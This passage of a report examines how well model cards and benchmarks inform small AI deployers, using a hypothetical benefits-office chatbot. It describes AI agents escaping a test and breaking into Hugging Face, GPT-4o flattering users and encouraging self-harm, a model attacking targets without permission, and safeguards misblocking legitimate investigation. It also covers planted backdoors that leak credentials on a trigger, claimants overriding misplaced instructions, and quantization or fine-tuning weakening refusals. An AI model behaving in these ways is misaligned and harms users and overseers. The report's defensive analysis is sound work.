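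But even large, skilled organisations may not examine what they buy. The hospitals in California's inquiry had far more staff than the benefits office, yet many took the vendor's word that a tool was unbiased. Some removed race from their data but did not report checking internally whether this affected bias. They may have had too little information, as Bonta argues, in which case better documents would help. But they might have deferred to the vendor even with better documents, and the inquiry cannot establish which is true.

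The reply is weakest for small deployers. At two minutes a page, one of the benefits office's engineers could read a 244-page system card in about eight hours, and could compare three such cards in three working days. The office could spare that time once. The larger obstacle is that the engineer would have to check for corrections and start again with each new model. This work takes the same time whether the office has 10,000 conversations a month or ten million, but a large company can spread it over many more users.

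Understanding the card is harder than finding time to read it. The engineer would need to know which tests resemble the office's own use and which omissions matter, and someone who has never evaluated a model has little basis for judging either. In this respect the office is closer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's consumer than to the capable organisation Chae and colleagues have in mind. A small hospital may be in the same position, and surveys suggest that hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to test predictive tools on their own patients.

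Small deployers also have less power to obtain information that the law does not require. Once the source attributes are no longer required, American providers will have to ask for similar information in their contracts. A large hospital group can refuse to buy without it, but a rural clinic usually can't. AMIA warned more generally that vendors might charge extra for features they no longer have to supply, and that smaller providers could not afford them. Legal 500 reports that ONC expects vendors to invest their savings in new technology rather than reduce their prices.

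Small deployers might benefit more from the advice of someone they trust who has read the model card than from a more detailed card. For example, a national agency could study the main models once for all regional benefits offices and publish two pages on which models to avoid and which questions a chatbot shouldn't handle. The agency's staff would still need the detailed card to write those pages.

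## What an open-weight release leaves to the deployer

Organisations that run an open-weight model themselves have to do much of the work that a hosted model's provider does for its customers. Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more open-weight models over the next year, according to a Capgemini survey cited in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Cost is one reason. The same article reports that coding costs fell by 90% at Revolut, a European online bank, after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. Companies of that size can spare people to run a model, but the benefits office has only two engineers.

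### The files in a release

Most of what a deployer downloads in the gpt-oss release, for example, is model weights. OpenAI lists their size as 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes) for the larger model and 12.8 GiB for the smaller. The weight files contain only numbers, so the deployer also needs serving software to load them onto a graphics processor and run the model.

The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The gpt-oss tokenizer has 201,088 possible pieces, and the weights work only with that numbering. An engineer who loaded the wrong tokenizer would notice quickly, because the model would produce nonsense.

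Mistakes in the chat template are harder to notice. The template puts a conversation into the format used in the model's training and marks who wrote each part. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow a ranking when instructions conflict. The system message ranks highest, followed by the message from the application's developer (here, the benefits office) and then the user's. If an engineer mistakenly put the office's instruction not to ask for bank details in the user's part of the template, it would rank no higher than anything a claimant types, and a claimant could override it more easily. The chatbot would probably still answer ordinary questions well, so the office might not discover the mistake until someone exploited it. The template also separates the model's reasoning from its final answer, and the office's software has to show claimants only the answer.

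OpenAI's reference code includes basic programs that let the models browse the web or run Python code. An office that used the Python program would have to keep the code the models run away from claimants' files. It could also leave out both programs, since OpenAI trained the models to work with or without them.

gpt-oss comes with a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, a usage policy and a model card. According to the model card, the models' knowledge ends in June 2024. This is especially important for a benefits office, which has to supply the current rules itself because the models have no information about changes after that date.

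### What a hosted service adds

OpenAI's open-weight release did not include the protections that surround the models in the company's own products. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists three kinds of control that a developer loses when it publishes weights: checks on users' identities, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it. Each requires the developer to control the connection between the user and the model.

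If the office ran the model itself, it would have to replace some of these controls. It would have duties with a hosted model too, as the table shows.

| Task | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the office's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | The provider runs general filters, and the office adds any that its service needs | The office chooses, runs and adjusts all of them |
| Abuse monitoring | The provider looks for misuse across its customers, and the office checks its own conversations | The office does all of it |
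| Rate limits | The provider limits the office's account, and the office limits each claimant | The office limits each claimant and protects the server from overload |
| Updates | The provider installs them, and the office retests its chatbot | The office finds, tests and installs them |
| Incident response | The provider can repair or withdraw the model, and the office corrects the advice it gave | The office does both, and may have to work around the fault |
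| Server security | The provider secures the model's servers, and the office secures its website and logs | The office secures everything |

For ordinary mistakes, the two options are closer than the table suggests, because a provider's general filters will not catch a wrong benefit deadline. Many of the provider's safeguards are there to stop much more serious misuse, such as developing biological weapons, which very few claimants will ask the office's chatbot about. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of such weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

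The provider has a greater advantage against deliberate attacks because it sees many customers. If someone finds a new way to trick the model at one company, the provider can block it for everyone. Anthropic used what it learned from accounts it had banned to strengthen its safeguards. An office that runs its own model sees only its own conversations and has to learn about attacks on others through security bulletins or other users.

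The office is partly responsible for rate limits under either option. The provider's limit applies to the office's whole account, so it may not stop one person from sending 100 messages. If a trick works on average once in 100 attempts, a daily limit of 20 messages per claimant would cut that person's chance of success that day from 63% to about 18%, although they could try again the next day.

### Building the missing safeguards

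OpenAI warns deployers of gpt-oss that they will need extra safeguards "in some contexts" but doesn't name the contexts or the safeguards, so the office has to work out both. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts measures for open-weight models into three groups: those built into the model, those in the software around it, and procedures. The office did not train the model, so it would mostly rely on software and procedures, such as a filter and a rule about when a caseworker takes over.

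Some companies release safety tools for deployers. A typical one is a filter, a second, smaller model that checks each message before it reaches the main model and each reply before it reaches the user. NVIDIA offers a toolkit called NeMo Guardrails that can run such checks, as well as content-moderation models and datasets for further safety training. In 2025 the company reported that this training had improved content safety by 6% and resistance to security attacks by 7%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. These gains are modest, and the figures come from the company that supplies the tools.

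The office would still have to tune the filter. Suppose 20 of its 10,000 monthly conversations are attacks, and the filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 18 attacks and about 100 innocent claimants, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false. For example, a woman might set it off by describing violence at home to explain why she moved. The office could make the filter less sensitive, but more attacks would get through. It could also have caseworkers review every flagged conversation, but they would then have to read about 118 more conversations a month.

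Critics often point out that anyone who holds the weights can switch such filters off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this trivial to do. This is a serious problem for a developer trying to prevent misuse by strangers, but it matters much less to the benefits office, because claimants reach the chatbot through the office's website and have no access to the filter.

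### Checking that the file is genuine

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published on these risks. The two companies warn that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise handle, and they list 30 types of risk in five groups covering security, data protection, harmful content, bias and the way people interact with AI. The benefits office could use the list to decide which risks apply to its chatbot, and would probably spend more time on data protection and bias than a software company.

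The advice to "establish provenance before behavior" means finding out where a model file came from before testing what it does. Other people may have changed or repackaged a model before a benefits office downloads it. Their changes can weaken its protections without making it worse at ordinary tasks, so a copy that answers benefit questions well could still be unsafe.

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures for this check. The developer calculates a short fingerprint from the model file and signs it with a secret key. The office calculates the fingerprint of its own copy and uses the developer's public key to check that it matches the signed one. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. CoSAI (2025), an industry coalition for AI security, also proposes model signing as a basis for trust between model producers and users. If a model has no signature, Microsoft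 and NVIDIA say the deployer should record its integrity as an open risk.

A recent experiment shows why testing cannot replace this check. The security company ProjectDiscovery used only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. When the researchers ran the altered model in a coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. The office's own tests would almost certainly miss such a backdoor, because nobody there would know the trigger. In another study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

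These experiments show that an attack is possible, but they don't show how many downloadable models contain one. A signature proves only that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, so it would not reveal a fault that the developer introduced during training, whether by accident or on purpose. Researchers at F5 Labs, who studied Chinese open-weight models, point out that developers usually don't disclose the training data either.

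F5 Labs also warns about Pickle, a file format that developers have often used to distribute models and that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Attackers have used it to spread malware, and a scan by the hosting site does not guarantee that a file is safe. The office can reduce this risk by choosing a format that cannot run code and downloading the model from the developer's own page. This is well within the abilities of two engineers, unlike building a filter.

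### How developers test open-weight models

A genuine file may still come from a developer that tested the model poorly for open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review published by RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and don't account for risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" for open-weight models. They also reviewed how developers had tested 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

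The paper on open technical problems, led by Stephen Casper, who also worked on the RAND review, calls for tests of deliberately altered models, because testing the original file may underestimate what people can do with it. OpenAI ran such tests before it released gpt-oss. It trained internal versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and concluded that even these did not reach the "High" level in its risk policy.

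Tests like OpenAI's help a developer decide whether to release a model, so the RAND count is a poor guide to how often a model will give claimants wrong advice. But it shows that the office shouldn't assume a developer tested a model in ways suited to open release just because the weights are public.

Deployers may soon get more help comparing models. NVIDIA launched a set of testing tools called Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built the risk categories from Microsoft and NVIDIA into a public safety ranking of open-weight and proprietary models. Its tests include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. The ranking would help the office choose a model, but the office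 would still have to test its own chatbot on benefit questions.

### Corrections and copies that nobody tracks

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version, and its customers did not have to install anything. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say has over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but copies already on other people's machines would not change.

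A correction to an open-weight model may depend on a third party to reach the deployer. Suppose a benefits office uses a copy of a model that a volunteer compressed so that it would run on cheaper hardware. If the developer finds a fault and publishes new weights, the volunteer has to notice, compress the new version and upload it. The office then has to notice that upload, repeat its local tests and replace the file. If the volunteer has moved on, the process stops there. The developer may not know that the office uses its model, in which case it cannot warn the office directly.

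*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes research on tracing such copies, including statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. The office could one day use these to find out which original its copy came from, and so which corrections it needs. For now, the simplest precaution is to record the model's exact version, source and download date, and assign an engineer to check for corrections.

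New weights may also arrive too late to stop a new attack, so Microsoft and NVIDIA advise deployers to keep several layers of protection that they can change quickly, such as filters, access restrictions and human review. If the office learned that its chatbot was giving dangerous advice about one benefit, it could send every question about that benefit to a caseworker the same day and replace the model later.

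Casper and colleagues also point out that researchers struggle to find out how far open-weight models have spread and what people do with them. Download counts are a poor measure of how widely a model is used, because one automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a single download can serve thousands of users.

Another way to study self-run models is to scan the internet for servers that accept requests from strangers. A scan can find security failures. If the benefits office left its server open, anyone could send requests straight to the model, without the chatbot's instructions or filters, and use up its computing capacity. But a count of open servers is better evidence of careless setup than of harm, because some may be abandoned experiments with no users or private data. The count also misses every server behind a firewall, including those whose owners give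 dangerous advice to their own users.

### What deployers gain from open weights

Open weights also have safety advantages, one of which is that the deployer can keep the model from changing. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that providers of hosted models update them regularly and do not always announce it. They cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. An office that tested a hosted chatbot in March might have a rather different one by June. If it keeps its own copy of an open-weight model, the weights change only when it decides to replace them. As Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, the office can also keep using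 that copy if the developer withdraws the model or changes its commercial terms.

A fixed file also makes independent testing more useful. Hosted services often run a model with hidden instructions, filters and other software, so outside testers cannot tell which part caused a result. With open weights, they can test the model on its own. If a national agency tested one version for all regional benefits offices, each office could compare file hashes to confirm that it had the same version.

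The weights also let a deployer see the probability the model gave to each piece of its answer, which a fully closed service does not reveal. Michaelov and colleagues note that most methods of estimating a model's confidence use these probabilities. The benefits office might send low-probability answers to a caseworker, but it would first have to check that those answers were wrong more often than the others.

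Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. South Korea's government temporarily removed the DeepSeek chatbot from the country's app stores over allegations that the company had sent users' data to China without their consent, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models. An office that ran one on its own machines could keep claimants' messages there, but it would then be responsible for protecting them.

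Running a model locally can also help when a provider's safeguards block legitimate work. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. At a benefits office, a hosted filter might well block claimants who describe abuse or self-harm, and the office may not be able to adjust it.

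Users of a popular open-weight model can also help one another. Many run the same file, so a solution that one engineer posts online may work for the benefits office. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that everyone can see the weaknesses in open models, which also lets people fix them. But no other user has to answer the office's questions, and the office's own engineers would have to judge which advice was sound. They would also need to be careful about which copy they downloaded, because people can remove a model's built-in protections and share the altered version.

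Companies disagree about whether openness makes AI safer overall. In a July 2026 letter published by Microsoft, dozens of companies argued that open weights let customers control their data and test models for their own needs, and that openness helps people find and repair weaknesses. They conceded that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA, which signed the letter, sells the processors that run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

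The benefits office can gain from open weights only if it has the equipment and skills to use them. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible, and gives the example of researchers who cannot afford the computing power that an open-weight model needs. The office could instead pay a cloud company to run the model. It could still ask for a fixed version, and could move the same model elsewhere if the company stopped offering it. The company would maintain the servers and might supply filters, but claimants' messages would leave the office's own machines.

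## Why a documented test result may not hold in the deployer's setup

A genuine model file and an honest model card can still mislead a deployer, because a test score describes the model only in one configuration, answering one set of questions. If the benefits office changes the configuration or the questions, its results may differ from the published ones. It may not know what it has changed, because developers and testers often leave out details of the original configuration. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of more than 130,000 reported results, 78% of the results omit at least one detail of the setup. The details most often missing are the limit on answer length and the sampling settings. Where the project could compare results from different setups, the scores diverged in 475 of 2,761 groups, or about 17%.

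### Instructions and chat templates

Even the form of a question can change a safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same test items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Scores were higher in the open-ended form, by about 5 percentage points on a test of social bias and about 20 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so Gringras attributes the gap to the method of measurement rather than a change in the models' underlying safety.

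The gap still matters to a deployer choosing a model by its scores. GPT-5.2 did best on the sycophancy test in multiple-choice form, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best in open-ended form. Claimants will type their own questions, so the open-ended ranking is probably the better guide for the benefits office. However, many safety tests are multiple-choice.

A faulty chat template can also change a model's results. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and vLLM is a widely used program for running such models. An engineer who tried to reproduce Kimi K2's official results on vLLM had to debug the model's tool calls, which are requests to other software to do something such as look up a record. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* now advises deployers to use only versions of the model with later chat templates. An office that had downloaded Kimi K2 early and left its copy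 unchanged would still have the old template.

### Number precision

Developers usually test a model at full precision, which for many models means storing each weight as a 16-bit number. Many deployers run a compressed copy instead. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The people who make these copies generally check that the model still gives good answers, but few check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

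*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good answers from a compressed model are a sign that it is still safe. In nine of 51 combinations of six models with various compression levels and methods, answer quality stayed level or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. In the worst case, a very small Llama model, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a milder example from medicine. The model that best kept its accuracy on exam questions after compression refused 37.3% of unethical medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits.

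The method of compression mattered a great deal, so the number of bits is a poor guide to what a copy will do. Seven of Kadadekar's nine cases came from the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. With Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, refusals changed by less than 3 points in all six models.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave a small Llama model 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's refusals. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the compressed 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so the drop is not clearly an improvement. At the benefits office, a model changed in this way might turn away claimants who describe their circumstances in an unusual way.

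Kaya then altered the weights at random by the same amount as the rounding had. On average these changes had almost no effect, which suggests that the result depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors. If so, nobody can predict a copy's behaviour from its size or general quality, and someone has to compare each copy with its original. The largest models in Kaya's and Kadadekar's studies have about 7 billion weights, compared with roughly 120 billion in OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, so the effects on frontier models could be smaller.

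### Serving software and hosting companies

An office that pays a cloud company to run an open-weight model also depends on that company's configuration. After Moonshot released its model Kimi K2 Thinking, users complained of odd test scores. Moonshot traced many of the complaints to wrong sampling settings. But Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosting companies.

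Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that in a November 2025 test of tool use, the model called tools 1,958 times on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 times on a service run by Fireworks, a hosting company. All the calls on Fireworks were in the correct format, so a check for errors alone would have found nothing wrong. If the office's chatbot looked up the benefit rules too rarely, it would answer more questions from memory, which might be out of date. Some variation is normal, since the model made 1,984 calls on Moonshot's faster service. Moonshot also competes with the companies it tests.

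Hosted models have similar problems, and the customer has even less chance of finding the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The share varied with where customers had bought access, never rising above 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying close to zero on Google's. A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some customers were affected much more than others.

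Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company began to investigate after users kept complaining. The faults arose months after release, so customers could not have learned about them from a model card.

### The harness

A harness is the software that feeds a model its task, gives it tools and manages its memory. Its effect can be very large, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, published on the same day. The test's organisers ran both. Part of the table shows that the gap does not come from how much reasoning they allowed the model:

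| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and requires a model to write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories, as OpenAI intended. OpenAI had already found that these two features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. It concluded in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that tests rarely measure a model in isolation.

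Readers can easily miss that two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the lower score came from the Standard harness, as TNW later acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%.

A benefits chatbot needs to remember what claimants say. If the software around the model (its harness) drops the oldest messages to save space, a claimant who mentioned a disability at the start of a long conversation might get advice that ignores it. The published scores would not reveal this problem because they come from a different harness.

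ARC-AGI-3 measures only capability, but Gringras's main experiment tested whether a harness also affects safety. It scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. The first let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and the second had another copy of the model criticise its answer. On average, neither changed the share of safe answers by more than 2 percentage points. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer and then combined the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

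Individual models' scores changed much more than the average, and in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a harness that made one model safer will do the same for another. Part of the effect probably comes from the question format, because map-reduce often removed the multiple-choice options before passing on each part. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to help build the test software, although the overall drop remained when he excluded that model from the analysis.

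Models may rank differently under different harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites, and the second estimate is very uncertain.

Safeguards can make published safety figures harder to interpret. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack targets without permission. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. It is unclear from this sentence whether Astra had those safeguards in the test. If it did, a deployer cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain without them.

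### Ordinary fine-tuning

The benefits office might want its chatbot to write more like its caseworkers. If it used an open-weight model, it could train the model further on a few thousand past enquiries and staff replies. These examples would be harmless, but training on them could still weaken the model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety.

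Training a model for a new task can damage its safety. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents tools for finding and repairing this damage, attributes it to the new training overwriting the small part of what the weights encode that safe behaviour depends on. The choice of training examples also matters. In an experiment described in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), researchers picked harmless examples that looked similar to harmful ones in the model's internal calculations, and training on them weakened the model's safety. A filter for offensive or dangerous text would not have caught these examples. In some experiments, narrow training has led to misbehaviour on unrelated subjects.

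Once the office has trained the model further, the refusal rates in the developer's card describe a different model. The office would have to test refusals again, preferably on more than one benchmark, because *SafeTune* warns that a single safety benchmark is unreliable. It could avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and adding a few sample replies to the chatbot's instructions. This would also change the configuration, but the office could undo it in a minute.

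### Different users and different questions

A deployer could copy the developer's configuration exactly and still get a different failure rate, because its users ask different questions. The overall rate depends on how common each type of question is:

> overall failure rate = sum over input types of (share of inputs × failure rate for that type)

Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong answer to 1% of ordinary questions and 10% of unusual ones, such as those about a child who lives with two households. If the developer tested it on 95% ordinary questions and 5% unusual ones, the published failure rate would be:

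> (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 10%) = 1.45%

If 40% of the office's questions are unusual, the rate is:

> (0.60 × 1%) + (0.40 × 10%) = 4.6%

With 10,000 conversations a month and one question in each, the office would give 460 wrong answers instead of the 145 it expected, even though the model has not become worse at either type of question.

The mix of questions can also change after launch. For example, the office might start with 9,500 ordinary and 500 unusual questions a month, then publish a help page that answers most of the ordinary ones. If the chatbot then gets only 750 ordinary questions and the same 500 unusual ones, its failure rate rises from 1.45% to 4.6%, but the number of wrong answers falls from 145 to about 58. An office that tracked only the failure rate would think the chatbot had got worse.

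The error rate also depends on which languages people use. In the invented model card from earlier, the model gave a wrong deadline in 4% of English answers and 11% of Spanish ones. An office with 10% of its questions in Spanish would expect an error rate of 4.7%, and one with 40% would expect 6.8%. But an office that also serves Vietnamese speakers could not calculate its overall rate, because the developer had not tested Vietnamese. Real tests have the same gap. Kadadekar's safety tests used only English prompts, so they cannot show whether compression weakens refusals in Spanish.

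To use the formula, the office needs to know the failure rate for each type of question and roughly how often it receives each type. It can estimate how often by sorting a sample of past enquiries. Without further testing, only the developer can supply the failure rates, and a card that gives one overall score does not include them. Even a separate rate for "unusual questions" may not apply if the office's unusual questions are harder than the ones the developer tested.

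### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have provided a clear example of a documented result that did not hold elsewhere. In 2018 the software vendor Epic released a model that used patients' records to predict who would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

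Epic's fact sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

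Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays, so only about one alert in eight would have been correct.

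Epic disputed the findings, objecting in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers used a hypothetical setup without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It says they chose a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also estimates that the model would have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

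Epic was right that each hospital has to choose its own threshold, but this does not explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases of sepsis. Hospitals could do little to improve the predictions themselves, because the formula in this first version was fixed, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains.

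A better explanation is that Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while the researchers used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The fact sheet could therefore have been accurate and still have misled a hospital that wanted to catch sepsis early.

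The Epic sepsis model's performance also depended on the patients. In outside tests at various hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A large cancer centre could not have predicted from one average figure how well the model would work on its own wards.

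In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this version at four American health systems, each of which had trained it on its own patients. The new version beat the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another. If the first site had copied the second's threshold from a document, it would have missed more cases than it intended. Most alerts were still false alarms at every site, and the researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally.

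### Reference configurations and test suites

Developers can help by publishing the exact configuration they tested and a test suite that deployers can run on their own setup. Moonshot did both when it released Kimi K2.6. It published its own service's scores, including 98.4 on a 2025 mathematics competition, and the sampling settings it had used. If a hosting company's copy scored 85 with the same settings, the benefits office would know something was wrong before asking the model any questions about benefits.

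Moonshot's suite has six checks. The first one tests whether the service applies the right settings, and the others cover reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot has not released the programming check. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that, for tool calls, the software sends Moonshot's own prompts to the deployer's service and compares the responses with those from the official service.

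The full suite took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, though one of the checks takes only five minutes. The benefits office is unlikely to have such machines, but it could ask its hosting company for the results or look at the public ranking of hosting companies that Moonshot plans to maintain.

None of the six checks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar's results suggest that a compressed copy could pass them all and yet no longer refuse many such requests. A developer could fix this by adding a set of harmful and harmless requests, with the original model's refusal rate for each type. Deployers would need to compare overall rates rather than individual answers, because in one of Kaya's tests, the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly in 8-bit copies, but the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts.

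A test suite shipped with the model also cannot cover the deployer's own users. It can show that the office has set up the model as the developer did, but not how the chatbot will answer claimants in unusual households or whether the office's own instructions have introduced a fault. Local evaluation is the only way to find out, and many organisations skip it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,425 American hospitals that used predictive models, in which only 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias.

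Bielick and colleagues want vendors to supply tools for local testing so that hospitals don't have to build their own. A similar tool could run the office's questions through a chatbot and count the errors by type and language. The office's caseworkers would still have to supply the questions and correct answers, and they may have seen few of the rarest cases. For rare medical conditions, Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their data or limit the AI to common cases. Regional benefits offices could also pool their unusual enquiries.

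## Which model behaviour resists being written down

Better tests and fuller test settings would improve the benefits office's documents but still leave some behaviour out. Staff at the developer may have noticed a fault without recording it. A behaviour may depend on too many circumstances to list. Or the developer may not have known about the behaviour when it released the model. These cases need different remedies, and asking for a more detailed model card mainly helps when somebody has already noticed the fault.

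### Faults that testers sensed but did not record

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had tested the update beforehand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

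The automated tests and the user trial looked good, but some OpenAI staff said the model "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test at this stage, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

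The testers had tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down. Scholars disagree about how much of it anyone could write down. In this case, OpenAI could have written a rough note saying that some testers found the tone odd and that it had not measured how readily the model agreed with users. An office planning to use that version could then have tried ten conversations in which a claimant wrongly insists on being eligible. But OpenAI had expected the changes to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes said too little about them.

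One correct hunch doesn't show how reliable such hunches are. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about nearly every version, their unease is weak evidence, and a developer would have some reason to want more evidence before delaying a release.

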